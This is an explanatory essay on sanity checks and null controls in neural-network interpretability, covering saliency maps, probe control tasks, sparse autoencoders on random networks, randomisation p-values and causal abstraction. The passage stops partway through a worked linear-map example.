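A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this method and several more elaborate ones. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random ones in 17 steps, working back from the output, and compared the map at each step with the original. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

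Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, gave clearly different maps once the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation.

For some other methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many blocks, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Integrated gradients multiplies a kind of average gradient by the image itself, so the image remains visible in the map even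 if the gradient is noise.

Gradient maps of random networks can also show outlines without any such multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single 3×3 filter, whose outputs pass through a threshold and are then summed. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby outputs are above the threshold. This pattern is the same everywhere in a uniform patch of the image but changes at an edge, so the map traces edges whatever the filter's weights are. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no model, produces very similar pictures. People who see the outline of a bird highlighted may well conclude that the classifier relied on the bird.

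*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions what a failure means, because it finds that the results depend on the images. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One model was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from a random network's, so both methods passed. A likely reason is that a faithful map and an outline highlight the same pixels when an image contains one object, but with two objects a faithful map has to leave out the one that doesn't determine the label.

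Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, so it is weaker evidence than some researchers take it to be. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and printed the resulting noise would pass too. The test is good at exposing methods that ignore the model, but passing it is little evidence that a method is right.

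### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Researchers who train probes use two controls with random labels, and the two are easy to confuse. One of them can't fail.

That one is the usual label shuffle. Write y for the shuffled label of a held-out example and ŷ for the probe's prediction. The shuffle makes y independent of everything the probe has seen, so

P(ŷ = y) = Σ P(ŷ = c) · P(y = c), summed over the possible labels c.

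When a probe is trained on randomly shuffled labels, its expected accuracy on held-out data can't exceed the share of the most common label, and with two equally common labels it is 0.5. This is true for any network, trained or random, and for a probe of any size. A drop to chance is therefore some evidence against leaks between training and test data, but it is no evidence that the network represents the property being probed.

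Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control that can fail. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each *word type* (each distinct word in the vocabulary) a random label from the same 45 parts of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be labelled an adverb in every training and test sentence. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, but a probe can still learn them by recognising each word from its activations and memorising its label. If a fraction s of the test words also appear in training, a perfect memoriser scores s plus chance accuracy on the remaining words.

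*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs):

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control-task accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
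| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes scored about equally well on the real task. But the large MLP did nearly as well on labels that ELMo could not have encoded, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about whether ELMo represents parts of speech. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, one MLP scored higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably help.

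Hewitt and Liang also ran their probes on a null model, an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. An MLP probe tagged parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy on this network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Linear probes were more selective on the second layer (31.4) than on the untrained network (20.6), so word identities were harder to recover from ELMo and the probe had less to memorise. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer adds nothing about parts of speech, but Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* concludes from the selectivity gap that a probe on that layer must be relying on something the network learned. That seems plausible, though selectivity is only indirect evidence for it.

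The same comparison shows a problem with selectivity, which changed with the network even though the kind of probe stayed the same. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after finding that a probe built from prompts scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggest the opposite. Low selectivity may mean that a probe is too powerful, or just that the activations make words easy to identify.

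Some papers call the shuffle a "control task". *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) randomly permutes the targets and computes selectivity from the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", but omits the rule that each word keeps its label. If every example gets its own random label and accuracy is measured on held-out data, selectivity is just the probe's accuracy minus chance. Every accurate probe would then count as extremely selective, including the large MLP that is barely selective in the table.

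Shuffling labels can still be an informative control if it preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning (copying it into another run) will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe that used only position would score the same on real and shuffled labels. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

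### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers score them automatically. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short explanation, such as "words about deadlines". A language model then uses the explanation to predict where else the feature is active. If it predicts well, the feature counts as interpretable.

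Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether random networks earn high scores too. They used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on up to five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
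- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word gets a different vector each time it appears

Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE by AUROC. On the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the fresh-noise version, included as a control that should fail, scored near chance. If they had used only that control, the interpretability score would have seemed to pass its negative control. But fresh noise destroys any link between a feature and the text, so almost any score would drop. The random networks are a more demanding control because they keep that link and remove only what the network learned.

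Trained and random models do not always get similar scores. On the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which automated scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Worryingly, the gap within Pythia narrowed as the models grew.

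The scores on random networks aren't exactly wrong, because a random transformer still gives each word its own vector and an SAE can find features that respond to a single word. "Active on the word *the*" is a correct explanation and an easy one to predict from. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens,

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as features came to respond to a wider range of words. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy therefore separates the two cases where the interpretability score doesn't, although Heap and colleagues note that it isn't a direct measure of how abstract a feature is. (The fresh-noise version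 had high entropy as well.) A high interpretability score is decent evidence that people can describe an SAE's features, and much weaker evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned to compute.

### Partly random sparse autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and kept the language model trained. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is. Its decoder gives each feature a direction and adds up these directions, weighted by activity, to rebuild the language model's activations. The paper tests three restricted SAEs. The *frozen decoder* version keeps its random decoder directions fixed throughout training. The *frozen encoder* version keeps its random encoder weights fixed and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The *soft-frozen decoder* version starts with random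 decoder directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 on *sparse probing*, which tests whether a single feature can predict a concept such as sentiment. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. This test swaps feature values between, say, Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

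These figures take the best baseline for each measure. For one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the individual results were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The 0.69 on sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at causal editing, and the 0.73 on causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at sparse probing. Across three model layers, with three training runs of each SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But on some measures, most of the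 score doesn't require a fully trained SAE. Guessing gives 0.5 on sparse probing, so the frozen decoder achieved about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because its directions can move partway from their random starting points towards the model's features. Let u be a starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction 0.8u + 0.6f also has length 1 and stays within the limit, and its cosine with f is 0.6. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with f. Korznikov and colleagues infer that this SAE can't be finding the model's features, because they calculate that the chance of some starting direction having a cosine of 0.8 with any given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But the decoder can learn a lot about the features without matching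 them that closely, and its success at causal editing may partly reflect that. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31 by the same argument, causal editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner null model, and the trained SAE scored well above it on causal editing.

A measure can also discriminate better on one model than on another. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a sparse-probing score of exactly 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, where the trained SAE scored 0.527. The causal-editing score averages how well an SAE changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An SAE that changes nothing can do well on the second part, which probably explains why the failed decoder scored so high. Causal editing is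 therefore almost useless for judging SAE quality on this layer. It is more informative on layer 12 of Gemma, where scores ranged from 0.400 to 0.739.

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance, which researchers would normally consider reasonable. One of these three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When the feature frequencies were more realistic, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the measures,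 not of SAEs in general.

### Measures that separate trained from random models

Soon after Heap and colleagues' result first appeared, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) responded in an appendix to their benchmark, *SAEBench*. They trained SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and on the same model before any training. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, although the scoring method differed somewhat from Heap and colleagues'. Sparse probing and *spurious correlation removal* both separated the two models clearly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender and tests whether removing a few SAE features linked to gender corrects it. SAEs on the random model did about as well as probes on its raw activations, or worse.

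This is good evidence that not every SAE measure is vacuous. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that they designed these measures to compare SAEs on one model, and that the two models differ even without an SAE. A probe on the full raw activations was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so some of the difference in sparse probing comes from the language model rather than the SAE.

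The random model scored higher on another of their measures, *targeted probe perturbation*, which checks whether removing the features for one class harms only that class's probe. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the measure tracks changes from a baseline that was much lower in the random model. Their warning is reasonable, but they say spurious correlation removal has the same weakness, so the favourable result on that measure deserves similar caution.

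Sparse probing distinguished a trained model from a random one in SAEBench, but barely distinguished a trained SAE from a frozen one in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments. These results are compatible because if the language model represents sentiment, some of the SAE's tens of thousands of features will correlate with it, even if the features are random. A high score is therefore evidence that the model contains the concept, but only weak evidence that the SAE has isolated it.

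### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found "active" regions because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. In the paper's example, a probe on the activations of BERT, a language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative at better than chance even though the model's weights were random.

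The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on B random networks and compute a p-value from the ranking:

p = (1 + number of nulls scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on a trained network classifies 80% of 1,000 reviews correctly, which is about 19 standard errors above the 50% expected from coin-flipping. Suppose researchers also train the same kind of probe on each of 99 random networks, so B + 1 = 100.

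| Random networks scoring 80% or more | p |
|---|---|
| 0 of 99 | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| 4 of 99 | 5/100 = 0.05 |
| 30 of 99 | 31/100 = 0.31 |

The extra 1 counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100 networks. It would come first 1% of the time and in the top five 5% of the time. The same reasoning works for any B, but with few nulls p can never be very small. With 19 nulls, the lowest possible value is 0.05.

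Testing every layer brings back the multiple-comparisons problem from the dead salmon study. BERT has 12 layers, so with a standard (Bonferroni) correction, at least one layer must have a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004. With 99 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and meeting the corrected threshold takes at least 239. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network takes only one test, so fewer random networks are needed.

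*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests what training added to BERT by comparing probes on the trained model with probes on 100 random networks. On film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none of the layers was distinguishable from the random networks, though the later ones were trending upward. On parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. Much of that information comes with the identity of the words, which random layers preserve.

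### Choosing what to randomise

A fully random network was hard to beat on film reviews, but for many claims it is too easy to beat. It can't answer questions, write code or follow instructions, so almost any score that depends on such abilities will drop. Suppose researchers say that a feature in a chat model represents deception. A random network would probably have no comparable feature, but it would also have none for topic, tone or grammar, and the chat model's feature might really track one of those. The comparison would only show that training mattered, which hardly anyone doubted. A matched control would be a network that has learned about topic, tone and grammar but not deception, and nobody knows how to make one exactly.

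A stricter control randomises only part of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses one to test the claim that language models contain a map of the world. It keeps the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, randomises the layers above them, and trains probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45 (where 1 is perfect), so they already contained much of the "map". After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The trained layers do add to the model's representation of space, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

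The paper lists other options, such as randomising one block at a time, using a partly trained checkpoint, or applying a random rotation to the activations. Rotation is a sensible null for a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes them together, but it can't work for an ordinary linear probe. If R is the rotation, a probe with weights w on the original activations x makes the same predictions as one with weights Rw on the rotated activations Rx, because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. Rotation also leaves the usual penalty on the length of w unchanged. Every null therefore gets the same score as the trained network, and with 99 of them p = 100/100 = 1, whatever the network has learned. Shuffled labels, which the paper also lists, are too easy to beat, since even a random network can do so if it preserves word identity.

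The results also depend on how the random weights are drawn. Heap and colleagues found that random weights matched to the scale of the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's own weights from before training did. Researchers who used only the untrained checkpoint would have found a larger gap and might have been more reassured by it.

Compute time is a fair objection to running many nulls for SAEs, but not for most probes. Randomising a network and retraining a linear probe takes little compute, so 99 nulls are practical. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so 99 would take nearly 1,200 hours. They recommend training three frozen baselines alongside any new type of SAE and looking at the gap on each measure separately. Three baselines are too few for a p-value below 0.25, but they are enough to reveal a measure on which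 random components do nearly as well as trained ones.

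## Interpretability results guaranteed by the mathematics of the method

Researchers need a randomisation test to find out whether a score depends on what a network learned. Some interpretability results need no experiment, because a few lines of algebra show that the method must produce them for every network. This guarantee is easy to see when it comes from a single direction, and harder to spot when it comes from a learned mapping or an average.

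### Refitting a probe after ablation

Suppose a linear probe reads a property along the direction w = (1, 0), and the activations for some input are x = (3, 4). The probe's reading is x·w = 3. To ablate the direction, researchers subtract the part of x that lies along w:

x′ = x − (x·w)w = (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4).

Projecting the probe's unit direction w out of an activation x gives x′ = x − (x·w)w. The probe's reading is then x′·w = x·w − (x·w)(w·w), which is 0 for any x because w·w = 1. The original probe therefore gives the same answer for every input, and its accuracy falls to that of a constant guess. This fall is not evidence that the property is gone from the activations.

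Projecting out the direction a probe uses leaves the other directions intact, so if one of them also tracks the property, a new probe can use it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which a network writes a property y twice, as h = (y, y). Projecting out the first coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe, which read that coordinate, fails completely, while a refitted one is as accurate as before. The model's task accuracy collapses if later layers read the first copy and is unchanged if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y was available throughout.

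Jiang tested this on small networks of five kinds, including transformers and recurrent networks. They had learned to track the parity of a string of bits, the product of a sequence of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. After one direction was removed, the refitted probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Removing the direction reduced a transformer's task accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task, while the reduction on the other two tasks was at most 4.9%. Researchers would normally take the large drop as a sign that the model depends on the property and the small drops as a sign that it doesn't, but neither conclusion follows, because the property was still readable in both cases.

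A better test removes directions one at a time, refitting the probe after each, until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang then deleted all the collected directions from the running model and compared the effect with that of deleting a random subspace of the same size. On parity and permutations, deleting the collected directions removed 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Deleting random subspaces removed at most 3.9%.

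A random subspace is a stronger control here than a single random direction. These layers have 128 dimensions, so the span of 100 random directions contains, on average, 78% of any fixed vector's squared length. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions reduced the transformer's above-chance accuracy by 59%, while removing 100 of the probe's directions reduced it by 93%. When 32 directions were removed, the reductions were 4% and 83%, a much clearer separation.

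This test also has limits. The procedure stops when linear probes fail, so their failure at the end is partly by design, and a nonlinear copy of the property may survive. In one parity network, a new probe's accuracy was down to 51.4% after 23 removals, but the model still solved the task. In pretrained models with 130 to 160 million parameters, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before the procedure reached its cap of 256 directions. Deleting dozens of directions may also remove other information that the model needs.

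One of Jiang's results was certain in advance, and the paper says so. In a 24-layer Mamba model, patching the last layer's activations from a run on the original input into a run on an altered input restored 100% of the original prediction, because only a fixed readout follows that layer. Patching one layer earlier restored 97.5% on parity. That figure is informative because the remaining layer could have mixed in information from the altered input.

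### A model that predicts its own future perfectly

The same problem occurs in automated scientific discovery. Physicists often want a simpler description of a complicated system, and a standard requirement is *closure*, which means that the future of the simplified variables can be predicted from their current values, without the full state. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* considers the reduction Q(x) = 0, which maps every state to zero. This reduction satisfies closure perfectly because its value is always zero, but it contains no information about the system.

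This reduction passed a closure test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. The other five failed numerically because the software had to evaluate the original equations at a point where they were undefined. A version that skips this evaluation passes on all 129, and more data would make no difference.

The paper adds a second test, which checks whether the reduced description preserves measurements chosen in advance. Write P(x) for the measurements in state x, P̄ for their average, and x̂ for the state reconstructed from the reduced variables. Leaving out a rescaling of the units, the score is

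1 − Σ‖P(x̂) − P(x)‖² / Σ‖P(x) − P̄‖²,

and a reduction has to score above 0.5. A reduction that keeps everything scores exactly 1. (This forced value was useful as a software check, because it exposed three faulty earlier versions of the test.) An empty reduction gives the same reconstruction for every state, and no constant has a smaller total squared error than the average, so its score can't exceed 0.

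Algebra also guarantees that the second test rejects the empty reduction, as it did on all 129 systems. Better evidence comes from 24 constructed systems with known answers. Closure alone accepted 47 of 72 null candidates there, while the two tests together accepted all 24 genuine reductions and none of the null candidates. On the 129 chaotic systems, the two tests together accepted nothing, so that benchmark shows that they can reject a bad reduction but not that they can accept a good one.

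The paper summarises such results with three rates:

- The *null acceptance rate* (NAR) is the share of null candidates that a test accepts.
- The *positive acceptance rate* (PAR) is the share of known genuine candidates that it accepts.
- The *consequence agreement rate* (CAR) is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that also pass an independent test of what the claim implies.

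PAR divided by NAR is the likelihood ratio of an acceptance. For closure on the constructed systems, PAR is 1 and NAR is 47/72, or 0.65, so the ratio is about 1.5 and a pass raises a prior probability of 50% to only about 60%. With both tests, the measured NAR is 0, but 72 candidates are too few to rule out a true rate of around 4%, and a different set of nulls could give a different rate.

### Similarity scores that ignore the mapping

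Researchers often compare two networks with linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a similarity score for two sets of activations. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two networks on the same inputs, with one row per input and each column shifted to have mean zero. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

A proposed mapping W from the first network's activations to the second's doesn't appear in the CKA formula, so the score is the same whether W is correct, wrong or absent. Even if we translated the activations with W first, rotating the result wouldn't change the score, because ‖YᵀXR‖ = ‖YᵀX‖ for any rotation R. This invariance is useful for asking whether two networks have broadly similar activations, but it makes CKA useless as evidence for a particular mapping.

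*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* demonstrates this on four pairs of Pythia language models. Its test accepted a mapping if either CKA or R² (the share of variance the mapping predicts) exceeded 0.5. The genuine mappings had a median R² of 0.82. Random rotation lowered the median R² to −0.96, which is worse than predicting the average every time, but left the median CKA at 0.61. The test accepted 12 of 20 null evaluations, and all 12 would have passed on CKA alone.

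The study then tried a check whose result depends on the mapping. It changed the activations in one model, passed the change through the mapping into the other, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. The median correlation was 0.80 for the genuine mappings and about zero for the rotated ones. The genuine mapping passed in all four pairs, and all 20 nulls failed.

### Rejecting every null without confirming the features

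A test can reject every null and still provide little evidence about the candidates it accepts. For each sparse autoencoder feature, the same study identified the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. If that token was more than four times as common as usual, the feature passed as a detector for it. The test rejected all 16 nulls, which were of four kinds on each of four model layers: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates scrambled, a real feature with added noise, and a feature that was almost never active.

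None of the nulls came close to passing. Their enrichment was at most 1.2, while the features used to build the noisy versions had enrichment of 137 to 187. The noise had destroyed nearly everything the test measures, and in the paper's words, "this suite tests little". A harder null would have been a feature that is strongly associated with a token but plays no part in predicting it.

The study looked for such cases by ablation. It took the 150 most enriched features from each layer, subtracted each feature's contribution from the activations, and checked whether predictions of the associated token worsened more than predictions elsewhere. Of the 600 features, 191 had tokens too rare to test in the held-out text, and 4 had no suitable control. Of the 191, 118 shared one token, the "send" in "Townsend", which was rare because it came from a single article. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining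 405 features, but only 0.5% of their matched controls, which were features from the same layer with similar activity but a different associated token.

The gap between 0.45 and 0.005 is good evidence that enrichment is informative about what a feature does. But more than half of the testable features failed, so taking enrichment as proof of a causal role would often have been wrong, or at least unsupported. Enrichment measures association, and none of the 16 nulls tested whether association implies a causal role.

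The other possible explanation is that ablation misses real effects. The table sets the study's gradient-based positive controls, which were reliable only in Pythia-160M, beside the features:

| Layer | Positive controls detected | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
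| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

In Pythia-160M, the test detected most of the positive controls but supported only 40% of the enriched features across the two layers, so poor sensitivity probably doesn't explain most of the failures there. At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, the features did much better than the positive controls, which were supposed to be certain positives. Removing the positive-control direction harmed other predictions more than the intended one 93% of the time, so the positive control seems to be at least partly at fault.

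The paper also tried activating each feature where it is normally inactive. This test supported 65% of the features, and 30% failed both tests. Failing one intervention test therefore doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.

### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

*Causal abstraction* is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Its main test is the *interchange intervention*. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, then replace part of the base run's activations with the corresponding part from the source run. They make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

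Suppose the task is to say whether "a = b" and "c = d" are both true or both false. The proposed algorithm checks each equality separately and then compares the results. In the base input, a = b is true and c = d is false, so the answer is "no". In the source input, a = b is false. Copying that value into the base run makes both equalities false, so the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". If the network works the same way, swapping the activations that encode whether a = b for those from the source run should also change its answer to "yes". *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

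The right part to swap is hard to find because a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, an invertible function φ that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In *distributed alignment search* (DAS), the standard method, φ is a rotation. Researchers train this rotation to make the network's answers match the algorithm's, without changing the network's weights.

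Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
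4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Every input has its own activations, so φ can identify the input and compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return activations that produce the algorithm's answer, since such activations exist under assumption 3. The map does the computation, and the network only has to be capable of producing each answer. A perfect map therefore exists whether or not the network uses the algorithm, so its existence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

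The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, but the experiments do. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the two names appear. Of the Pythia models they tested, those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. With a nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. After training, the two smaller models scored lower than their randomly initialised versions, though the algorithm could still be aligned to them.

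In the 410-million-parameter model, the ability appeared only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map had near-perfect IIA before the first step and throughout training. A linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely but sometimes exceeded it, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task.

In practice, flexible maps don't fit every algorithm. On the equality task, one proposed algorithm copied the first item and did the rest in a single step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every map, including the nonlinear one. Sutter and colleagues suspect their map was too small, since the information seemed to be in the activations. A nonlinear map reached over 80% IIA for a different algorithm on an untrained network.

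### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

Researchers can respond by allowing only linear maps, but their conclusions then depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues are less comfortable with the assumption and cite evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly. They call this a dilemma because researchers using a linear map may miss a real variable, while those using a flexible map may find one that the network doesn't have. Researchers who trained probes had the same argument years earlier and never settled it.

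Testing the map on new inputs helps if they differ from the training inputs in a relevant way, such as by using unfamiliar names. The nonlinear maps for the sentence task did well on held-out sentences, but IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data, so a map that also worked on unfamiliar names would be much better evidence than one that worked only on familiar ones.

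A restricted search can fail, so a high score is not inevitable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carry in problems with four-digit numbers. At two checkpoints of a model, the swap produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems. The rates on the problems used for tuning were also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search had failed to find an alignment even on those problems. This failure doesn't prove that the model has no carry variable.

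An average can also hide the inputs on which an alignment fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) connects two inputs if swapping works in both directions. Clusters of connected inputs show where the alignment holds, so researchers can limit their claim to those inputs.

The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* applies randomisation tests to a well-known DAS result. The claim is that BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, has separate variables for negation and for the relation between key words. The best of three trained alignments had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.952, while a fully random BERT scored 0.36 to 0.39. The gap is reassuring, but the post also notes that random networks reached 0.64 on a simpler task in the original DAS work when the hidden layer was very wide.

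The post's claim that DAS passed every check cleanly seems too generous. When only the final classifier was random, the network's own F1 score fell from 0.999 to 0.760, but IIA stayed at 0.947. When the top two encoder layers were also random, F1 was 0.333 and IIA was 0.699. On a balanced task with two answers, a network that always gives the same answer would typically get an F1 of 0.333. The post concludes from the first result that the causal structure lies in the representations rather than the readout, but training the rotation may have supplied some of the behaviour that the network had lost.

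Another of the post's checks tests two wrong algorithms, which scored 0.507 and 0.503. One had shuffled answers and the other used random variables unrelated to the input, so if the scores come from held-out data, they had to be near chance, as they would be for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A sensible but wrong algorithm would be a more informative control, and the post suggests trying one.

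### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Parasite Features* and found that restricting the map to linear functions isn't enough. They consider an absurd rule under which "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule, so no alignment should make it look as if it does.

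Suppose one neuron encodes the subject's gender, g, as −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and has no outgoing connections. Another direction, n, controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". A sentence about one man has coordinates (g, n) = (−1, −1) and a sentence about one woman has (1, −1), since both subjects are singular. Now take the linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g).

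- The base sentence, about the man, becomes (−1, 0).
- The source sentence, about the woman, becomes (1, −2).
- Swapping the first coordinate into the base gives (1, 0).
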